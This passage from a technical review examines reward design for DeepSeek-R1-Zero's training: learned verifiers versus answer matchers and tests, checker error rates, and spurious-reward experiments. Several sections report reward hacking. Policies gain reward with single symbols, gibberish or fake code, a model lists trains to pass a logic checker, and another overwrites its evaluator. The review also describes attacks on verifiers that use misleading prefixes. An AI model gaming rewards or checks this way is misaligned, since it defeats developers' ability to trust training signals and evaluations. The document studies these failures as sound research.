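| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Math-Verify and an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Math-Verify and the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | 17.8 |

The off-the-shelf model improved the average by 2.3 points when used as a reward. The fine-tuned model did worse as a reward, even though it was better at judging answers that Math-Verify had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct answers among these, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its acceptances were also more reliable.

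After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier suddenly rose. To check whether the answers had improved, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge the responses. GPT-4o's scores diverged from the training reward and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to get the reward by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long meaningless text, and its benchmark accuracy then collapsed.

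This case is much closer to what DeepSeek feared than its own helpfulness curve is. The task was mathematics, an independent judge confirmed that the reward had become misleading, and the researchers could identify which outputs were responsible. This happened even though the verifier had access to the reference answer, an arrangement DeepSeek had described as robust.

The hybrid design could not prevent the problem. Math-Verify correctly rejected the curly bracket, but rejected answers went to the learned verifier, which could accept them. This setup recovers correct answers that the rules wrongly reject, but it also exposes the reward to the network's mistakes.

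Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers with 471 questions and 13 kinds of bad answer. The table shows the success rates of three of these attacks, in percent. A misleading prefix is a phrase claiming that the answer is correct.

| Verifier | Misleading prefix | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
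| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning halved the rate at which gibberish fooled the verifier, to 10.6%, but that was still often enough for the policy to discover it. The off-the-shelf model was also easy to fool, although the policy never exploited it during training. The researchers suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find its weaknesses. If so, a verifier that works well with a seven-billion-parameter policy could still fail with a policy as large as R1-Zero.

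### Learned rewards that held up

The verifier most robust to these attacks, xVerify-3B, is discriminative, which means it gives a verdict directly, whereas a generative verifier writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think this reasoning is a weakness, because a misleading phrase in the answer can steer it towards the wrong verdict. They also suggest that training a network to choose between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore irrelevant text.

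One experiment tested whether a neural reward leads to reward hacking by using xVerify-3B as the reward. Its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the gap did not grow. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above the best result in the training table, and did not collapse at the end. Using a neural network in the reward therefore does not always lead to reward hacking, at least for a run of this size.

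Some developers used learned rewards for mathematics before these experiments. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math combined an outcome reward model with rules to stabilize training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), published in the same month as R1, used a reward model that reasoned about a mathematics answer before judging it against the reference. The finished Kimi k1.5 model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1-Zero's 77.9%.

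The two systems differed in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show which reward was better. Kimi k1.5 does show that a developer could reach this level with a learned verifier in the system. Huang and colleagues later found that generative verifiers, the kind Kimi k1.5 used, were easier to fool, so either the training did not expose the verifier's weaknesses or they did too little damage to prevent a strong result.

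The most direct challenge to DeepSeek's position is *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a reward model to score programs without running them. Its team, which is separate from DeepSeek-Coder-V2's, first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary test-based rewards on 24,000 programming problems and saved the programs the model wrote during training. Programs that passed every test became good examples for the reward model. The bad examples were programs that failed any test, along with programs written for other problems.

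They also put a simple rule in front of the reward model. A program checks that the response contains a single block of code with valid syntax. If it doesn't, the reward is 0. If it does, the reward is

ln(1 + e^z)

where z is the reward model's raw score. This formula always gives a positive number, so valid code always earns more than invalid code. A raw score of −3, for example, becomes a reward of about 0.05.

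The team then trained two base models on the same problems with different rewards. The table shows their average scores on four programming benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork's general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| ACECODER's reward model for code | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

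CodeScaler beat test-based rewards by 1.55 points on the smaller model and 4.23 on the larger one. The benchmarks ran the finished programs, so the policy could not have got these scores merely by writing code that the reward model scored highly. CodeScaler also beat test-based rewards on average on two other training sets, where the tests had been generated automatically.

The CodeScaler team attributes the improvement to graded scores, the same advantage DeepSeek saw in learned rewards in early 2024. A reward model can rank the programs in a group even when all of them fail, so the policy may learn from hard problems before it can solve them. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Given one correct and one incorrect program, CodeScaler scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time.

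The other two reward models both did worse than tests. When the researchers extended the training set to 44,000 problems, training with Skywork's model collapsed as the responses became extremely long, and performance with ACECODER's steadily declined, while CodeScaler remained stable. Adding the code check and the adjusted reward formula to Skywork's model raised its results on three benchmarks by two to four points, but most of CodeScaler's advantage came from its better training examples.

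These examples came from tests. When the researchers trained a second version of CodeScaler on results from weaker, automatically generated tests, a policy trained with that version scored 11.6% on Codeforces problems instead of 16.0%. Good rules were therefore still needed, but the developers used them to train the reward model rather than as the reward itself. DeepSeek had done essentially the same for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and the learned reward did better in both comparisons.

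DeepSeek's claim that learned rewards are vulnerable is well supported, since three of those described here led to collapse or decline. Its decision to avoid them entirely on reasoning tasks is harder to defend on current evidence. But in early 2025, DeepSeek could not have known which designs would keep working for more than 10,000 training steps on a very large model, and none of the later successful designs was tested under those conditions either.

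### What a reward model would have cost

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the supervised data took 5,000. DeepSeek does not give a separate figure for training its reward models. These figures also appear to leave out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

Training one reward model like DeepSeek's helpfulness model would, by a rough estimate, have added little to the compute used for the R1-Zero run. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model in a single pass over 66,000 pairs of responses, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If both responses in every pair had reached that limit, the training would have covered about 1.1 billion tokens. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would match that total if they averaged about 200 tokens each, and most were far longer.

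Frequent retraining would have required many more tokens and new examples. If DeepSeek had retrained the reward model every 400 steps, as often as it replaced the reference model, it would have needed 26 rounds totaling up to 28 billion tokens. R1-Zero's whole run would contain the same number if its rollouts averaged about 5,300 tokens. Each round would also have needed new examples. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-V3 had made at least 264,000 comparisons to produce the 66,000 pairs.

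A changing reward also makes progress harder to track. If the average reward rises after the reward model is retrained, the policy may have improved, or the new reward model may give higher scores to the same outputs.

A neural reward model also has to score every rollout. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, so using a similar model for reasoning would have meant running a very large network on millions of long outputs. DeepSeek's training system already had a stage for running reward models and the reference model needed for the KL penalty, so adding one would not have required an entirely new design.

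In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding the small off-the-shelf verifier increased training time by 25.7%. The same percentage increase for R1-Zero's run would be about 26,000 GPU hours, or $52,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The actual cost would depend on the verifier's size and how often the system used it, but a company that had spent about $6 million on the base model could have afforded an expense of this order.

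Rule-based rewards also have drawbacks. They need reference answers or tests, which people or other programs have to produce beforehand. DeepSeek's checks also ran slowly, although they needed no GPU memory.

For code, a reward model can be faster than running tests. CodeScaler compared the two approaches by choosing among eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems. It took 517 seconds to run all the programs on eight tests each, and 146 seconds to score them with the reward model on one GPU. Generating the tests took another 979 seconds, but R1-Zero's code questions already had tests. In mathematics, a reward model has no comparable speed advantage, because an answer matcher usually compares only one short expression.

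## Where rule-based checks go wrong

DeepSeek preferred rules partly because it considered them harder to exploit than neural reward models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, collects evidence that answer matchers and test suites often give wrong verdicts, and that in some experiments models learned to take advantage of them. This evidence does not support two stronger claims mentioned in the survey. One is from a review that presents training on verifiable rewards as effectively free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler, and the other is from a paper that calls exact matching unhackable.

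### Two kinds of error

A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Each kind of error has its own rate:

false-positive rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

false-negative rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a model gives 400 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and the checker rejects 40 of the right answers and accepts 6 of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Some papers instead report the share of rejected answers that were right, which here is 40 out of 634, or 6.3%. That figure can't be used as the false-negative rate because it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker.

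In GRPO, one error changes the advantages of the whole group. If the matcher rejects one of the four right answers in the earlier group of 16 tagged rollouts, that rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48, and training makes a correct solution less probable. The advantages of the other three right answers rise to +2.08. If a group has only one right answer and the matcher rejects it, the model learns nothing from the question.

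### Right answers that matchers reject

Answer matchers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues found a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark but rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

How often a checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on the software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal. Every rejection is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to judge the answers. The table shows the results for four configurations.

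| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not parse |
| Text clean-up descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |

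Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop at the end. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on about half of the pairs they both judged.

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the percentages don't strictly rank the checkers. The spaces-and-punctuation test compares them more fairly because every checker received the same 15,704 rewrites. The two Math-Verify configurations rejected 50.0% and 37.2% of them, and the checker derived from DeepSeekMath rejected 4.4%, but it also rejected 35% of rewritten square roots.

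The audit also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose in training, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. For example, they may rarely put a stray full stop inside the box.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real model outputs. They had a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answer each problem in the Big-Math dataset four times, and collected 226,000 boxed answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined these answers, and in 87,000 cases (38.5%) both judged the answer correct. The researchers checked 200 of these cases by hand and disagreed with only one.

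The paper's abstract wrongly describes the result as 38% of all the model's responses, when the 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses. Big-Math has over 250,000 problems, so the model wrote about a million responses. If nearly all the responses that weren't rejected were right, the false-negative rate would be about 10%, close to the rate Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500. The rate would be higher if fewer of those responses were right.

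The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Any one of these can be handled by adding a rule to the matcher, but Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories, so covering them all would take many rules.

The researchers also measured the effect on training. Early in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the rule-based checker found no right answer in half of the groups, compared with 35% for the language models. The model could have learned from the questions that account for this difference, but didn't. The training set probably exaggerated the problem, because the researchers picked questions on which the checker had passed only one of four answers from a strong model, and some of those questions must have been hard to grade rather than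 hard to solve. Repairing the false negatives raised the final score modestly, from 51.8% to 54.5%, according to the survey.

A wrong reference answer causes both errors, because the checker rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches the reference. In another experiment in the survey, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

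Matchers can also accept wrong answers if their tolerance is too loose. The SymPy-based checker in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted any off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or larger (such as 10,001 for 10,000), but none below that. AIME answers stop at 999, so this error doesn't affect them, but DeepSeek's training questions had no such limit.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

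Tests tend to err in the opposite direction, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. The 2023 paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* demonstrated this by expanding the tests for the HumanEval benchmark 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. The paper also found mistakes in 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions.

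*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) ran a similar comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The larger set presumably rejected the others for behaviour that the problems did not specify, so adding tests can create false negatives as well as remove false positives.

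Weak tests do more damage on harder problems. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs written by Qwen3-4B against only the public tests for three programming benchmarks. The first column of figures is calculated from the share of wrong programs that the tests caught.

| Benchmark | Wrong programs that passed | Passing programs that were wrong |
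|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.8% | 24.0% |
| TACO | 12.1% | 64.5% |

The false-positive rates are similar, yet nearly two-thirds of the rewarded programs on TACO would have been wrong, because the model seldom solved TACO's problems. The two percentages imply that only about 62 of every 1,000 programs were right. About 113 of the 938 wrong programs also passed, outnumbering the right ones.

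DeepSeek used hidden tests, which should catch more mistakes than public ones, but any test suite with gaps can still pass wrong programs. When correct programs are rare, as they are early in training or on the hardest questions, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most of the reward goes to wrong programs.

Bug fixes are also difficult to test, because the tests that come with real software cover only part of what it should do. The survey reports an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote incorrect fixes to try to make them pass. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. Because the attacker was deliberately searching for incorrect fixes that would pass, these rates don't measure how often an ordinary model would pass by mistake.

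Rajan also had language models write new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the known correct fix. DeepSeek's filter for model-generated contest tests would have caught this kind of defect, because it discarded any test that a correct submission failed.

### What guessing earns on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the matcher's problems with notation, but blind guesses earn the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, as calculated earlier. If lucky guesses count as false positives, this rate is far higher than any reported for mathematics matchers.

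GRPO treats correct guesses on multiple-choice questions like real solutions. If four of 16 rollouts guess correctly on a question with four options, each of those four gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the model had solved the problem in a quarter of its rollouts. With eight options and two correct guesses, the advantage rises to +2.65.

The noise from lucky guesses mostly cancels out over a long run, but it would not if the answer key had a pattern. Suppose C were the right answer to 30% of four-option questions. A model that always chose C would earn the reward 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and training would strengthen the habit on questions it couldn't answer. In describing its 22,000 science questions, DeepSeek does not say how evenly the right answers were spread across the letters.

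On a multiple-choice question, a model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others earns the reward half the time. This is less of a problem than rewarding a blind guess, because ruling out options takes knowledge of the subject. But the check can't distinguish partial knowledge from a full solution in any single rollout.

### How much of the signal survives

For errors that strike at random, one number summarises a checker's quality. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

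J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Youden's index, J, is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, or equivalently 1 minus its two error rates. This difference matters because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference in reward between right and wrong answers can guide training. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. Cai and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge on the same benchmark. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

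*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects GRPO in a simplified model of training. If J is positive, the language model learns, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is 0, it drifts without improving, as it would if a coin toss decided the rewards. If J is negative, the reward favours wrong answers and accuracy collapses.

They also show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds the average for wrong answers by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The next table applies their formula to checkers with different errors.

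| Checker | J | Gap if 50% of answers are right | Gap if 5% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rejects 10.4% of right answers | 0.896 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Accepts 10.4% of wrong answers | 0.896 | 1.80 | 2.52 |
| The language-model judge | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The second and third checkers have the same J and do equally well on questions of medium difficulty. On a hard question, the one that accepts wrong answers loses almost half of the signal, because its false positives outnumber the right answers and increase the spread of the rewards. On a question the model has nearly mastered, the one that rejects right answers loses more. So for a model learning hard problems, an overly strict matcher does less harm than an overly lenient test suite.

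An experiment by Rad and colleagues fits this calculation. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards at random. The model reached 20.8% with accurate rewards, according to the survey. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most reward errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

Some models can learn from much less accurate rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

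### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In practice, a rule makes the same mistake every time it is applied to the same kind of output, and a model can learn to produce that kind of output. The theory assumes instead that errors occur at random, whether an answer is right or wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so they could always calculate the true score. They trained two models, with starting accuracies of 20.6% and 16.2%, for up to 500 steps each. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

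| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output naming a programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

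The Qwen model lost about three points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word, the model lost 21 points or nearly its entire score, depending on the word.

The polite word did limited damage because the models added it to solutions that were mostly sound. Soon almost every output earned the reward, so accuracy stopped improving. To earn the reward with the other word, the models began writing what looked like program code and making up its output. They did this instead of the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

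The researchers explain the difference by how common the rewarded feature was when training began and whether outputs with it were already better or worse than average. When the feature is common, progress stalls if it goes with good answers, and the model gets worse if it goes with bad ones. A rare feature that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

J doesn't capture any of this. A checker that accepts some wrong outputs but never rejects a right answer cannot have a negative J, so the theory would never predict a collapse. A higher initial J doesn't guarantee better training either. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near-misses, so that the checker accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed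 the model consistently to one side.

False negatives were far less harmful, even when they were systematic. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Almost no answers earned a reward at first, but the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved. A model can often adapt to an overly strict matcher in the same way, by settling on notation the matcher recognises, but this doesn't help if the matcher cannot parse the reference answer.

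These were artificial faults in a simple task, but the SymPy-based checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 has a similar one, a tolerance of 0.01%. When the researchers started from an instruction-tuned model, that tolerance was enough to stop progress early, and wider tolerances led to collapse.

### A deterministic checker that models exploited

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a benchmark of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "trains with a red car go east". Many different rules can be correct, so the checker runs the proposed rule and checks whether it gives every train the right direction, rather than comparing it with a stored answer.

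A list of the eastbound trains also passes this check, although it explains nothing. To catch such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran the same output again. The renaming makes a list of names fail without affecting a real rule.

GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the original check with a list or a disguised list on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 Mini did so on 59 when set to reason at length and on none when set to reason briefly. The full GPT-5 did so only four times across all 1,000 puzzles. Several models without this kind of reinforcement learning, including GPT-4o, never did.

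OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, so this comparison cannot prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. Two OLMo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards never listed the trains either, though a successor with longer training did so 13 times. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed version. With the original check, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while performance on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renamed version.

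The checker in this experiment was a fixed program with no neural network. It worked as programmed but tested less than its designers wanted, which is enough to refute the claim that rules can't be gamed. It was also easier to fix than a reward model would have been, because one extra step, the renaming, removed the incentive to game it.

Weak tests do not always lead to this result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on MBPP's original tests with training on stricter ones. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2. The amount of reward given to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps.

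The outcomes probably differ because listing the trains works on every puzzle, so training can reinforce it thousands of times. A gap in the tests for one programming problem lets through a particular bug, but that bug usually doesn't help on the next problem. A code checker becomes much more dangerous if programs can interfere with the checking itself, because that trick works on every problem. In one experiment in the survey, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of cases, and its true success rate fell to 1.2%.

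### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer matcher checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. In the competition problem with the answer 12, a rollout that never rules out the factoring 17 × 17 but still ends with 12 gets full reward, although its argument is incomplete and a human marker could deduct a point.

The matcher made no mistake if the reward is meant to measure right answers, but it produced a false positive if the reward is meant to measure sound reasoning. In the second case, a matcher with a J of 1 for answers would have a lower J for arguments. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, since a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. They expect strong optimisation to push models towards whichever is easier to produce.

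An accuracy reward that checks only the final answer can reinforce bad arguments, but it does so less when they seldom lead to the right answer. A blind guess at an AIME answer has one chance in 1,000 of being right, and a method that happens to work on one problem will usually fail on others and lose reward there. Over a large and varied set of questions, the reward therefore favours reasoning that generally works, whether or not it is complete or a reader could check it. The reward hardly discourages bad arguments on four-option questions, where one guess in four succeeds.

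DeepSeek left out proofs, the tasks in which this gap matters most, so R1-Zero never received a reward for the validity of a whole argument.

### What is known about errors in R1-Zero's training

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* discusses reward hacking only for the helpfulness reward model used for R1. DeepSeek explains what earns the reward on reasoning questions but gives no false-positive or false-negative rates for the answer matcher or the tests, and no results from checking their verdicts by hand.

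DeepSeek may have found no problem, but a rising reward alone would not have shown whether there was one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers can observe during such training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Developers need extra information about correctness, for example from auditing a sample of outputs.

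R1-Zero's benchmark scores provide some of that information. Its accuracy on AIME and MATH rose over thousands of steps, which rules out a collapse like the ones in the arithmetic experiments. DeepSeek's Codeforces evaluation used tests written by experts, so a model that had only learned to pass weak training tests should have done badly on it. R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, about three times what guessing would give on its four-option questions.

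The scores don't rule out milder harm from checking errors. If the matcher rejected a tenth of correct answers, or if some tests passed wrong programs, R1-Zero might have learned more slowly or stopped a few points lower than it could have, and the published curves would look much the same. The effect could also differ by subject, since mathematics could lose training signal when correct answers are rejected, while science could gain noise when lucky guesses are rewarded.

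Evidence from other models is a weak guide to the size of the loss. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. A larger model might find flaws that a smaller one cannot. But GPT-5 produced four lists compared with GPT-5 Nano's 368, which suggests that a larger model might also have less need to exploit such flaws.

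The survey recommends that developers report both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. DeepSeek could still do this for R1-Zero if it kept the rollouts. A sample of a few thousand would give a much better estimate than any comparison with other systems.

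## How much of the improvement the correctness signal explains

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers. Researchers disagree about what the reward contributed. Some think it taught the model new ways of reasoning. Others think the model had already learned them in pretraining, and the reward only made it use them more reliably.

A correct reward could be essential even if the model learned nothing new from it, because training still needs a way to separate good reasoning from everything else the base model might write.

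### The case for teaching and the case for eliciting

The argument that the correctness signal teaches the model new abilities depends on how much many small updates can add up to. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of one in 1,000. It would write the whole solution about once in a million attempts, which is effectively never. But if the first step also helps on easier questions, training can make it common there, and the model then becomes much more likely to find the full solution. After thousands of updates, the model could be solving problems in ways that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts.

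GRPO can reinforce only what the model has just written, which is the starting point for the argument that it elicits abilities the base model already has. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO in a simplified setting and concludes that it works only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

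DeepSeek describes its own base model similarly in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which says the mathematics and code in the pretraining text had exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then identify and improve the good ones.

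### DeepSeek's own evidence

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their outputs grew longer but became repetitive, and neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, so DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

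Another DeepSeek experiment is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1, and DeepSeek chose it to be sure that the pretraining text contained no outputs from reasoning models. The table compares the trained model's scores, in percent, with those of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

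| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's) | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The 2025 contest took place after Alibaba released the base model, so memorised answers cannot explain the 18.1%. But the comparison leaves out the base model's score before DeepSeek's training run, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from that run.

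A seven-billion-parameter model did well on AIME after DeepSeek had found that a model of that size could not improve. Pretraining most likely explains the difference. Alibaba built Qwen2-Math specifically for mathematics, whereas DeepSeek does not identify the small models that failed or say what data they were trained on. If pretraining is the reason, a base model's "capacity" depends on its training data as well as its size, which favours the eliciting view.

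DeepSeek takes the Qwen2-Math result as further evidence that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. But even without the outputs of reasoning models, text written before o1 shows people checking their work and trying again, in forum threads and worked solutions for example.

DeepSeek also counted how often R1-Zero's outputs used ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

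The overall rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outputs also grew much longer. Longer text contains more of these words even if the model reflects no more often per page, and DeepSeek doesn't report a rate per token. The late surge in "wait" is harder to explain by length alone, although it came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. But Liu and colleagues found "wait" in the base model's outputs, so training seems to have made an existing habit much more frequent.

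### Rewards that ignored the right answer

If the improvement depends on the reward being correct, a false reward should not help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward. The table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
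| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

For some models, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, but they often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as Python code, without running it, and tends to do better when it does. The share of these outputs rose from 65% to over 90% during training with false rewards. They concluded that training had amplified a useful habit without adding new ability, and they attributed the change to GRPO's clipping.

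If a coin flip decides every reward, each token's probability should be pushed up as often as down. Clipping upsets this balance because it blocks updates that would push the probability further outside an allowed range but allows those that would bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the usual range, 0.8 to 1.2 times the token's previous probability. A token at 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, and training pulls it back from both. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so the only pull left is upwards, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

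In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping, and accuracy often improved even without clipping. They also calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the ordinary part is noise that tends to cancel out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping can add up.

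Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models because most of their rollouts are right, which leaves few wrong ones to reward. In support, they report gains for two models outside the Qwen-Math family, QwQ-32B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps before its training broke down.

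That starting score is suspiciously low. DeepSeek measured 89.1% for the same model with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed it only 8,192. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this kind of objection against several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the papers' starting scores with official or standardised results and argue that the baselines were badly measured. They add that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

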